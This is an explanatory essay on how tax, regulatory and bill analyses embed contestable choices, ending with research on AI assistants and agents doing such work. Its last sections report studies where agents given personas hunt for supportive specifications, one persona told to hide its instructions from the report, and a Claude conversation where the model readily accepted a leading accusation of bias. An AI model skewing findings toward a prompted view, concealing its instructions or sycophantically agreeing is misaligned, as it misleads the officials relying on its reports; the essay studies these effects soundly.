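Now suppose that both households already receive this tax cut, which expires next year, and that the reform makes it permanent. They gain $600 and $9,000 compared with current law, under which the cut ends, but nothing compared with current policy, which assumes that expiring provisions continue.

Congress argued over which baseline to use in 2025, when it extended the 2017 tax cuts. CBO estimated that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law. Senate leaders used a current-policy baseline, under which the same bill slightly reduced deficits. Defenders of that baseline say that people judge a tax bill against what they pay now. Critics reply that it lets Congress pass a temporary tax cut at a low official cost and later renew it at no official cost. Now that the act is law, its provisions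 are part of the current-law baseline, so tables from 2024 and 2026 can both be labeled "current law" but be based on quite different taxes.

The definition of income affects a household's place in the table and its percentage gain. The Tax Policy Center starts with adjusted gross income, a figure from the tax return, and adds items such as employer health insurance, food assistance and untaxed Social Security benefits. A retiree with a taxable pension of $15,000 and $25,000 in untaxed Social Security has an adjusted gross income of $15,000 but an income of $40,000 under the Center's broader definition.

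Even the broad definition leaves out gains on shares and property that the owner hasn't sold. In 2021 Greg Leiserson and Danny Yagan, then White House economists, counted those gains as income and estimated that the 400 wealthiest families paid an average federal income tax rate of 8.2 percent. On the usual definition, the rate for the highest earners is above 20 percent. Critics of the lower figure point out that a paper gain may vanish before anyone can spend it.

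The analyst also has to decide who counts as one household. The Tax Policy Center uses the tax unit, which is a single person or married couple plus any dependents, so an unmarried couple sharing a home counts as two. CBO groups people who live together and divides their combined income by the square root of the household's size. A family of four with $80,000 ranks above a single person with $50,000 if the analyst ignores size, but after CBO's adjustment the family has the equivalent of $40,000 and ranks below. Surveys can measure how much people save by sharing a kitchen, but not whether parents are worse off because their income also supports children they chose to have.

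### Time, behaviour and who pays

Most tables cover a single year, and the year chosen can affect the results as much as the policy does. In December 2017 the Tax Policy Center estimated that the 2017 tax law would raise taxes for 5 percent of taxpayers in 2018 and for 53 percent in 2027, after most of the provisions for individuals were due to expire.

Measuring income over a lifetime can also change who appears to lose, because many people with low incomes this year are students, retired or between jobs. In "Lifetime Incidence and the Distributional Burden of Excise Taxes" (1989), the economist James Poterba ranked households by spending, which follows lifetime income more closely than one year's earnings do. Taxes on fuel, alcohol and tobacco then appeared to burden the poor much less. There is still a strong case for using annual income, because a family short of money this month can't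 spend what it will earn in ten years.

Analysts often assume that people change their behaviour in one part of a study but not in another. Suppose an investor sells shares at a profit of $100,000 every year and the tax rate on such gains falls from 20 to 15 percent. In its revenue estimates, the Tax Policy Center assumes that investors respond by selling more, in this case about a fifth more, so the investor pays $18,000 instead of $20,000 and the government loses $2,000. The distribution table nevertheless shows the investor gaining $5,000, the saving on the original sales. The extra sales are voluntary, so the tax on them isn't counted as a burden. This is sensible, but it means that the gains in the table don't add up to the policy's cost to the government.

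Disputes over simulations of benefits are usually about how the benefits would affect work. Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a larger child tax credit would cut child poverty by 34 percent if nobody changed jobs or hours. They also predicted that 1.5 million parents would stop working, which would reduce the effect to 22 percent. Other economists expected far fewer to stop. The number is an empirical estimate, and an analyst who leaves behaviour out is in effect assuming it is zero.

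Somebody also has to pay for a tax cut, now or later, but many tables leave this out. The reform for the two households costs $9,600, and the next table shows each household's net gain under different ways of raising that sum.

| How the $9,600 is raised | Household earning $30,000 | Household earning $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the table | +$600 | +$9,000 |
| Same amount from each household | −$4,200 | +$4,200 |
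| In proportion to income | −$273 | +$273 |
| In proportion to tax paid before | +$443 | −$443 |

The same tax cut can leave a poorer household better or worse off, depending on how the government pays for it, which the bill may not specify. The 2025 act paid for part of its tax cuts by reducing spending on Medicaid and food assistance. Tables of its tax provisions alone showed a small average gain for the lowest income group. CBO included the spending cuts and estimated that the poorest tenth of households would lose about $1,200 a year, while the richest tenth would gain about $13,600.

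### Who bears a tax on companies

When companies pay corporate income tax, the loss ultimately falls on people. Shareholders may earn less, workers may get lower wages and customers may pay higher prices. Economists call the final division of a tax's burden its incidence, and they have never agreed on the incidence of the corporate income tax.

The Tax Policy Center assigns 60 percent of the corporate tax to shareholders, 20 percent to owners of capital in general, 20 percent to workers and none to customers. The other scorekeepers have published similar divisions. JCT assumes that owners bear all of a change at first and that workers' share grows over time.

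| Organisation | Owners of shares and other capital | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 82% | 18% |
| Tax Policy Center | 80% | 20% |
| CBO | 75% | 25% |
| JCT, long run | 75% | 25% |
| JCT, at first | 100% | 0% |

Workers therefore bear between $18 billion and $25 billion of a $100 billion tax increase in the long run. All four organisations adopted these figures in 2012 or 2013. Before then, the Tax Policy Center had assigned the whole tax to owners of capital, so its estimate of workers' share rose from zero to a fifth even though the tax had not changed.

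Research supports a wider range of estimates than the scorekeepers use. In "Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?" (2018), Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch studied changes in local business taxes in Germany and found that workers bore about half of the tax. In 2017 the White House Council of Economic Advisers predicted that a cut in the US corporate rate would raise average household income by at least $4,000 a year, which would require gains to workers far larger than any in the table. Few economists outside the administration accepted that figure. The German result is harder to dismiss, although a local tax may fall more heavily on workers than a national one because companies can avoid it by moving to another town.

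The scorekeepers' agreement comes close to what Manski called a conventional certitude. It makes their tables easy to compare, but a reader who sees four organisations reach similar results could mistake them for independent confirmations.

Analysts sometimes choose to leave a tax out entirely. The Tax Policy Center assigns the estate tax to the people who leave the estates, whereas CBO and JCT don't include it in their incidence analyses. A large cut in that tax would mostly help wealthy families, but a table based on CBO's or JCT's method would not show that benefit.

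### Weighting dollars by income

A distribution table leaves the reader to decide whether $600 for one household matters more than $9,000 for another. Distributional weights put that decision into the calculation by making a dollar count for more when it goes to someone poorer. The usual formula is

weight = (median income / group income)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If income rises by 1 percent, the value of another dollar falls by about ε percent. At ε = 0, every dollar counts the same. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 set ε at 1.4 for agencies that chose to use weights. A dollar then counts 2.64 times as much for a group at half the median income as for one at the median, and 0.38 times as much for a group at twice the median. The British Treasury uses 1.3, which gives 2.46 and 0.41.

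Suppose the median income is $80,000. At ε = 1.4, the poorer household's $600 counts as about $2,370 and the richer one's $9,000 as about $1,415, so most of the weighted benefit goes to the poorer household. At ε = 1, the figures are $1,600 and $2,400, so most of it goes to the richer one. The two gains count equally at a switching value of about 1.18, and nobody can measure ε precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below that.

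The case for weighting starts from the common observation that $600 means more to someone who struggles to pay rent than to someone who doesn't. Supporters add that leaving dollars unweighted is not neutral. Cost-benefit analysis values things by what people would pay for them, so it gives more influence to the wishes of rich people, who can pay more. Economists who defend the unweighted method answer that a government can choose the policy with the largest total gain and then compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. Supporters of weights reply that the compensation seldom arrives.

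Large weights also have consequences that many people would reject. At ε = 1.4, a dollar for the household earning $30,000 counts 25 times as much as a dollar for the one earning $300,000. A programme that took $20 from the richer household, wasted $19 and gave $1 to the poorer one would pass a weighted cost-benefit test.

The law professor and economist W. Kip Viscusi, one of the peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, urged the White House to drop the weights. Viscusi (2024) explains in *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4* that evidence that a dollar matters less to a person as they get richer doesn't show how much it matters to one person compared with another. Economists infer how people value money from their choices, and those choices would look the same if one person felt every gain and loss ten times as strongly. He is right, so the weights rest on an assumption that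 people are broadly alike. Most supporters would accept that assumption. An analyst who adds up unweighted dollars and calls the total a gain in welfare is also comparing people, but with a different weight.

Viscusi's more practical objection is that agencies already favour the poor by using one average figure for the value of everyone's safety. He calculates that the average is 1.9 times what workers at the tenth percentile of income would pay. If the average is $13 million for each death avoided, these workers' own figure is about $6.8 million. An analyst who applies a weight of 2.64 gets $34 million from the average but $18 million from the workers' own figure.

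The final Circular told agencies to take this into account. But according to Viscusi, it gave no general procedure for doing so and relied on an assumption the evidence doesn't support about how the value of safety rises with income. This objection concerns double counting, so it is a reason to apply weights carefully, but not necessarily to abandon them.

Viscusi also thought the weights expressed the Biden administration's values rather than society's, and predicted that no Republican administration would keep them. The January 2025 order that restored the 2003 Circular removed them. Viscusi did want agencies to report who gains and loses, using the same income groups for every rule, which would let readers compare rules and apply their own weights.

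### When the transfer is the purpose

Cost-benefit analysis without weights works especially poorly for rules that move money between people. Suppose a rule takes $1,000 from the richer household, gives it to the poorer one and costs $20 to run. The $1,000 loss and the $1,000 gain cancel out, leaving a net loss of $20. With weights at ε = 1.4, the result would be a net gain of nearly $3,800.

Greg Leiserson, now at New York University's Tax Law Center, argues in an October 2026 proposal for The Hamilton Project that the standard method doesn't suit tax and transfer rules because it leaves out their purpose but counts their paperwork. A rule that raises revenue or expands a benefit will therefore usually fail. He adds that this gives critics an easy but misleading argument and could make the rules harder to defend in court.

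His example is a 2024 Treasury effort against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, which the department expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of it, the analysis listed only one economic effect, which was that businesses would save $163 million in compliance costs. The $100 billion estimate covers the whole effort, not just the part being reversed, but the analysis would have left out the lost revenue however large it was.

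About half of the major rules that the White House reviewed between 2002 and 2023 were of this kind. Leiserson would exempt tax rules from the requirement, as presidents did for most of the past 40 years. He would also exempt rules on Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, the health insurance marketplaces and food assistance. Agencies would still publish an analysis but choose its form. In a November essay excerpted in Speck's *Leiserson & Bryant* (2026), Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant say that economic analysis of such rules is useful when it helps officials judge whether the compliance costs are worth bearing.

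The proposal would stop agencies from publishing a net figure that leaves out a rule's main effect. It would also give them more freedom to pick a flattering measure, and the two-household table shows how much that choice can change the result. An agency could address much of this concern by publishing the dollar gains and losses for each income group next to the compliance cost.

### What assistants get right, and what they inherit

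Assistants have become much better at the arithmetic since July 2025, when *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that the best models correctly calculated fewer than a third of a set of simplified federal tax returns. The models misread tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility.

The most current test is *PolicyBench* (2026), from PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that publishes open-source microsimulations of the US and British tax and benefit systems. Models estimate up to 18 tax and benefit amounts for each of 100 American households, without tools and using only what they learned in training, and their answers are compared with the output of PolicyEngine's software. Among 46 models on the leaderboard of September 30, 2026, GPT-6 Sol came first with 95.0 percent of answers exactly right, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.0 percent when it could reason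 first, but 84.0 percent when the test format switched off its extended reasoning.

These scores are for single amounts, but a distribution table combines many amounts. If errors occurred at random, a model that got 95 percent of amounts right would get all 18 right for about 40 percent of households. An assistant should run a calculator or write code instead of working from memory.

*Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) tested this for the research firm Mathematica on 35 tasks using Census survey data. Without access to the data, models often made errors large enough to change a decision. With data and code, they got between 75 and 92 percent of the descriptive tasks right, though those models were from before March. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) found that letting a model run and revise its code raised its success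 rate from 79 to 97 percent on 40 tasks. This removed most outright failures but only some of the wrong estimates, presumably because a model gets no warning when its code runs but produces a plausible wrong number.

All of these tests check for arithmetic error, where the answer departs from what the rules and data imply. Anyone with a reliable calculator can find such an error. With an inherited default, by contrast, the assistant calculates or copies correctly but doesn't tell the user that it has taken an assumption from a model or published table. PolicyBench can't detect this, because an AI model earns full marks by matching PolicyEngine's software, including any contestable choice built into it. Such choices hardly matter for one household's tax bill, since the law fixes most of the answer, but they matter much more when the user asks who gains from a reform.

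Suppose a user asks who would benefit from a lower corporate tax, and the assistant accurately reports a Tax Policy Center table. The answer then relies on a 2012 decision to assign a fifth of the tax to workers and on the convention of assuming that nobody changes their behaviour. If the user asks the assistant to check its work, it will probably confirm only that the figures match the source.

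## Summarising a bill

The writer of a bill summary decides which provisions to include, which to put first, whose account of the bill's purpose to repeat and what to call the things it does. Supporters and opponents of the bill would often decide differently. Checking each sentence against the bill's text can confirm that it is true, but doesn't test these choices. Readers also have no number to change in a written summary, whereas they can redo a cost-benefit analysis they distrust with a different discount rate.

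### Selection, order and purpose

Suppose a state legislature is considering a health insurance bill with 40 sections. Section 4 requires insurers to cover mental health care in the plans they sell to small employers. Section 17 gives rural clinics $30 million. Section 31 gives insurers twice as long to pay hospitals. A staffer asks an assistant for a one-paragraph summary, which has room for perhaps three or four provisions. Most readers wouldn't notice if the summary left out section 31, but it might be the only section a hospital's finance director cares about.

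ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article for Singapore's civil service, points out that what a summary should include depends on what the reader needs to do. A summary of a meeting may record the final consensus and leave out the objections. That suits someone who has to carry out the decision, but not someone who has to judge whether it was a good one. The article adds that readers can easily skip irrelevant material, but an omission can do real harm because they don't know what to look for.

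Order also matters, because many people stop after the first sentence. A summary that opens with better coverage and ends with higher premiums contains the same facts as one that does the reverse, but it will give a hurried legislator a different idea of the bill.

A bill's purpose is harder to summarise because sponsors usually supply one, often in the title. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to raise or lower inflation by no more than 0.1 percentage points the following year, and most of the Act's new spending went to clean energy and health insurance. An assistant that calls it a law to reduce inflation presents the sponsors' description as its own, and adopting the opponents' description would be no more neutral. The assistant can attribute each side's claims and then describe what the law does.

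### One provision, three ways

Section 4 of the invented bill would require the health plans of employers with 50 or fewer workers to cover mental health care on the same terms as other medical care, with equal copayments and visit limits. These plans cover 2 million workers. The state expects premiums to rise by $90 per worker each year, or $180 million in total. The increase would pay for additional care for 200,000 workers, averaging $900 each.

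| Written in the words of | Summary of section 4 |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit | The bill closes a gap in patient protections by guaranteeing workers at small firms equal coverage for mental health care. |
| Those who pay | The bill imposes a new coverage mandate that adds $180 million a year to the cost of insurance at small firms, whether or not their workers want it. |
| Neither (operative effect) | Insurers must cover mental health care in small-employer plans on the same terms as other care, and may no longer sell these employers plans without it. Premiums rise by about $90 per worker a year. In a given year, about one worker in ten receives additional care, worth $900 on average. |

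All three summaries are accurate. "Gap" implies that something should exist but doesn't, and "protection" implies that workers would otherwise be harmed. "Mandate" is literally correct, but people tend to use it for requirements they dislike, and "burden" would go further by implying that the cost is unwelcome or excessive. The summary for those who benefit leaves out the cost, while the one for those who pay gives the cost but doesn't mention that anyone receives care.

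Describing the operative effect means stating who must do what, who may no longer do what, who pays and who receives. This is the best of the three approaches for a reader who hasn't taken a side, but it still involves judgments. The description here covers only one year, in which 1.8 million workers pay $90 and receive no extra care, while the other 200,000 come out $810 ahead. A supporter could object that this misrepresents insurance, because a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down hasn't wasted the premium, and a worker who is well this year may be ill next year.

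"Premiums rise by $90 per worker" also doesn't show who bears the cost. The employer may pay the insurer but recover the money by giving smaller raises. The same question of incidence arises with the corporate tax.

The strongest argument for the requirement is missing. If mental health coverage is optional, most people who buy it expect to use it. Insurers raise the price to cover their costs, healthier customers drop out, and the price rises again. Economists call this adverse selection. If it is severe, a requirement can make coverage available at a price that even some healthy workers would gladly pay. Whether it is severe in this market is partly a factual question, so a careful summary could report the argument as the supporters' case without endorsing it. But the summary would then spend a whole paragraph on one of the bill's 40 sections.

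### Claude and the "value-add"

The wording of the operative-effect rule comes from a conversation with Claude that the libertarian Cato Institute published. While discussing a regulation with a Cato writer, Claude described a more restrictive mental health coverage mandate as a "value-add", and the writer objected that the mandate raises premiums for people who don't value the coverage. Claude had earlier taken another loaded phrase from a statute, and the writer said both phrases put the winners from regulation ahead of the losers. The writer then asked whether there was a reason for this "budding pattern" and whether Claude valued some humans less than others.

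Claude agreed with nearly all of it. It restated the provision as extending federal rules to small-group plans that federal law exempts, which is a gain for some people and a "compelled purchase" for others. It mentioned adverse selection as a contested argument for the mandate. Claude traced its choice of words to the writing it had learned from, including agency preambles, statute titles, Congressional Research Service reports, and journalism. It said this literature mostly uses the beneficiaries' vocabulary, in which mandates are "protections", their absence is a "gap" and their repeal is "erosion". It promised that from then on it would describe what a bill does, and would either quote loaded terms and attribute them to a source or remove them.

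This reply is weak evidence of why health policy reporting leans the way it does, though the writer treats it as an explanation. The question was leading because it named the fault and its direction and asked Claude only for the cause. Two phrases from one conversation can't establish a pattern, although Claude said they did. There is also little reason to assume that a model's explanation of why it chose a word is accurate.

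Models tend to shift their answers toward the political slant of a question. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one test, the models received the same question in each side's terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Their answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 percent for closed commercial models. When the questions contained opposing claims, for example that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy grow, the average difference was 1.14 points. This larger difference needs some caution, since a model may be agreeing with the claim without changing its position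 on the policy.

Claude might therefore have confessed just as fluently to the opposite bias if a user had complained that "compelled purchase" insulted people with depression. The post reports no such test. Still, the criticism of "value-add" was right whatever the cause, because the term judges the mandate from one side. Claude's explanation is also plausible, and researchers could check part of it by counting how often health policy documents use each side's terms.

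The same sensitivity could affect ordinary requests. A staffer who asks how section 4 closes the coverage gap may get a different summary from one who asks what the new mandate will cost, and neither will see the other's summary.

### Which speakers survive a summary

Omissions, unlike loaded words, are not visible in a summary. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) found a way to measure them in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. They had five models produce 2,000 summaries from 1,242 speeches in 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller ones, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

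For each speaker, a separate model reconstructed the speech's issues, positions, arguments and proposals from the summary alone. The researchers scored how closely the reconstruction matched what the speaker had said. The score fell if a summary left a speaker out or credited their argument to someone else. Three human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96 percent of them accurate.

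Speaking in the middle of a debate was a serious disadvantage. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the least position bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this bias.

Changing the procedure worked better. In the hierarchical method, the model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then combines those notes, grouping them by theme in one version, before writing the final summary. According to the researchers' fitted equation for Claude Sonnet 4, the theme version raises the score for a speaker halfway through a debate from about 0.17 to 0.26 but lowers the first speaker's from about 0.46 to 0.38, so the method partly redistributes attention among speakers.

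The Claude models' summaries also varied by party, keeping more of what left-of-centre speakers said. The difference was mainly in how much of a speech reached the summary (recall), not in whether the summary misrepresented it. Phi-4 showed a similar tilt, but it became measurable only after the hierarchical method had stopped the model from dropping so many speakers. Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations.

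The researchers did not test bills, but sections 17 and 31 are closer to the middle of this one than section 4 is. Earlier work they cite found that hierarchical summarising helped with scientific papers, which have a set structure, but made results worse for other texts. A bill is already divided into titles and sections, so it seems well suited to this method. An assistant could summarise all 40 sections before deciding which to mention, and the staffer could read the list of summaries.

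ETHOS suggests showing readers the omitted material in groups. An official summarising public comments might see that one group contains only greetings while another contains complaints from people who care for relatives, and decide to include the complaints in the summary. The official still has to review the omitted material, but as a few groups instead of thousands of separate comments.

### Calmer than the source, but still framed

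Studies of news summaries seem to disagree. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) used 20,344 articles on divisive US issues and found that summaries by several well-known models tilted towards the Democrats. The tilt was largest on gun control and health care.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, asked the broader question of whether a summary pushes any interpretation at all. Their benchmark, FIFO, contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, most of them a sentence long, from 27 systems. In one case, the human-written summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary instead described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both fit the facts, but the model's wording also implies how readers should feel about them.

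Three models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts labelled 320 summaries as a check. The experts agreed with 77.8 percent of the "framed" votes and judged 16.3 percent of the "not framed" summaries to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used those two percentages to correct each system's framing rate. After correction, human writers framed about 53 percent of political news summaries and 31 percent of those on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 often exceeded both rates. Smaller models frequently had lower rates, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation.

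In July 2026 a much larger study of newer products reached a more favourable result. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets. They used the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet as an ordinary user would. The summaries were less slanted than the original for about 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones, and 95 percent of neutral articles received neutral summaries. The browsers were also fairly accurate. In an average summary, only 2.5 percent of the sentences contradicted the article.

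The browsers reduced slant unevenly, toning down 41 percent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23 percent of those hostile to them. The two rates were nearly equal for articles about Democrats. Xia and colleagues think the difference may reflect how the articles express their views, which is possible, since a summary can drop a flattering adjective more easily than an unflattering fact. Edge stood out, reducing slant in 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. The results exclude two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise them.

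These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose a columnist attacks section 4 as a job-killing handout to therapists, and an assistant summarises the column as "The bill closes a gap in mental health coverage but raises costs for small firms." The browser study would count this as an improvement because the summary is less slanted than the column. FIFO could count it against the assistant as framing, because "gap" carries a judgment. The summary also omits the columnist's argument about jobs, which is the kind of loss the parliamentary study detects.

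The studies also used different comparison texts. The browser study compared summaries with articles from outlets that included MSNBC and Fox News, which had plenty of slant to remove, while FIFO compared them with single sentences written for the BBC. FIFO's systems are also several generations older, so some of the difference in results may be real improvement.

A tendency towards the centre would explain much of the browser result. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles under different instructions, and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge the politics of the summaries. When told to be faithful to the article, no model matched the article's political label more than 44 percent of the time. Most errors were towards the centre, which is a defect for a reader who wants to know what a partisan source argued.

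The models were also worse at writing from the right than from the left. Gemini judged 84.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's deliberately left-leaning summaries to be left-leaning, but only 61.3 percent of its deliberately right-leaning ones to be right-leaning. For Grok 4, the figures were 95.3 and 83.4 percent. Some of this gap may come from bias in Gemini's judgments. But a staffer who asks for section 4 in each side's words, as in the table above, should check that opponents would actually use the words attributed to them.

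None of these studies tests the Cato writer's complaint directly. The browser study used GPT-5.2 to rate slant, and the model's ratings agreed with a human's on 80 percent of a sample of 100 texts. If health policy writers usually call mandates "protections", a rater familiar with their writing could easily score the word as neutral.

### What a document is about

An assistant has to decide what kind of document it is reading before it chooses which provisions to include and how to word them. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) studied this with AI policies. They gave six commercial models the same instructions and a checklist of 31 items grouped under national security, safety, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The models scored each item from 0 to 100 by how strongly a document addressed it.

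The models usually identified the same main subject but differed on how much a document covered other subjects. For the artificial intelligence provisions of a US defence bill, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored national security at 38.75 and both antitrust and civil rights at zero. For the same document, GPT-5.2 scored safety at 46 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it at 43.75. A reader who relied on DeepSeek's scores would have had no reason to look for effects on civil rights.

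A shorter article, *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), gives another example. The Biden administration had issued a rule, since revoked, on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. When the researchers asked what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all called it a national security document. When given the detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still classified it mainly as an export control. Across the study, Grok typically assigned more than 70 percent of its total score to a single subject.

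This doesn't make Grok wrong. The researchers compared the commercial models with their own system, which scores a document by how closely its passages resemble the checklist in meaning and spreads its scores much more evenly. It gave the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which curbs the power of large technology platforms, 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 100 and 2.5. Many lawyers would find Gemini's scores closer to the truth, and deciding how much a secondary provision should count is itself a value judgment.

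Carvão and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their system's even scores do not show that it is better, and its method may push scores towards the middle. The method detects whether a document discusses a subject but not whether a provision promotes or restricts it, so a section creating a right and one abolishing it could score alike. The five subjects and the weights within them reflect the team's priorities. The team tested one style of prompt and cannot say whether the differences between models come from training, product design or ordinary variation between runs. Companies have since replaced the models tested.

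They advise agencies to record which model and version staff used, how they prompted it and what checks they ran. With such a record for section 4, a colleague could give the same bill and instructions to a second model and see whether the summary had left out the $90 premium increase or the 200,000 patients.

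## Giving the data analysis to an AI agent

When a user asks an assistant what a rule costs, the assistant usually gives an estimate that someone else calculated. An agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, can instead take a dataset, write the code and produce a new estimate. In doing so, it makes the choices that an economist would otherwise make.

Suppose the invented insurance bill has become law and the state wants to know whether section 4 has reduced employment at small firms. The agent has to decide whether to count jobs or hours, which other firms to compare with, how many years to cover and what else to adjust for. A complete set of these choices is called a specification, and two defensible specifications can give opposite answers.

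### The same data, different answers

Human researchers have the same problem. In a 2018 project led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) objects that the study tested several hypotheses, because the data offered two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke,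 2023) answers that the study was meant to reproduce a common situation, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and data that look suitable for testing it. Policy questions tend to take the same form. When a minister asks about "immigration", someone has to decide whether that means the share of residents born abroad or the number of people who arrive each year.

The researchers had also stated their views on immigration law before they started. Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) found that teams that favoured looser laws estimated more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, while teams that favoured tougher laws estimated more negative ones. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, the paper reported a gap equal to the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.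 Five decisions, including how to measure immigration and which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of that gap.

That result is disputed, and only nine of the 71 teams favoured tougher laws. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the pattern, and that correcting it makes the effect non-significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that their conclusions need no correction. Both pairs used the same data and reached different conclusions, as the teams they studied did. The evidence that teams reach different answers is much stronger than the evidence that politics explains the differences.

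### Telling an agent what to look for

Experimenters can easily give an AI agent a new set of beliefs and have it run a study again, which they can't do with a human researcher. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025. They used Silberzahn's referee data, data from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American survey data on whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology. Every agent received the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate.

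The prompt also gave each agent one of five personas. The first was neutral, the second suspected that the hypothesis was false, and the third was convinced that it was true. The fourth was told to search for the most supportive specification it could still defend. The fifth was told the same thing much more bluntly, and was also told not to mention these instructions in the report.

The share of runs in which agents declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one in the television data, and 66 points higher in the programming data. These gaps mostly reflect obedience, since the two most confirmation-seeking personas included instructions to find support. Merely telling an agent to expect a true or a false hypothesis changed the results modestly. Obedience still matters because readers of the report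 may not know what the agent was told to do. Bertran and colleagues want analysts to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected about a third of the runs. It rejected 21 to 23 percent of those from the first three personas and more than half of those from the two that looked for support. Removing the rejected runs reduced the differences between personas but did not eliminate them.

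### Telling an agent what to believe

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect without asking for any particular result. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a paragraph of opinion, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. For the question about immigration and social programmes, the paragraph favoured much tougher immigration laws for half of the agents and looser ones for the other half. Each agent ran ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then picked one of the hundred to report. The researchers used the same design to study whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether gut bacteria affect body weight.

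On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results. The anti-immigration agents tended to report that immigration reduces support for social programmes, and the pro-immigration agents tended to report that it increases support. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two groups' average estimates of the change in support were 2.0 percentage points apart. The gap among human teams was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72 percent of it.

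That percentage is a loose comparison. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, whereas Borjas and Breznau had sorted them by their views on immigration law, and the agents' personas combined the two. But the gap between the agents doesn't depend on the human figure. It shrank to 0.8 points but didn't disappear when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to break any link with attitudes. Agents can therefore produce opposing findings even when the data contain no such link.

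According to the logs, the two sides' estimates were nearly identical after the first round. They moved apart over the next nine rounds, as agents used earlier results to decide what to try, and moved further apart when the agents chose which specification to report. Two agents with opposite personas ran almost the same simple regression and found small negative effects. The anti-immigration agent recorded a consistent negative effect, while the pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries were probably distorting the estimate and planned to adjust for them. Either response is reasonable, but an analyst who looks for flaws only in unwelcome results will usually reach the conclusion they wanted.

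This may also explain why Bertran and colleagues found so little effect from stated expectations. In both studies, belief alone had little effect on an agent's first attempt. The prompts in the second study also told agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round, so each agent got ten reminders. If that is the reason, a staffer who mentions a view once has less influence than one who keeps repeating it while asking the agent to refine the analysis.

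### Disagreement without a persona

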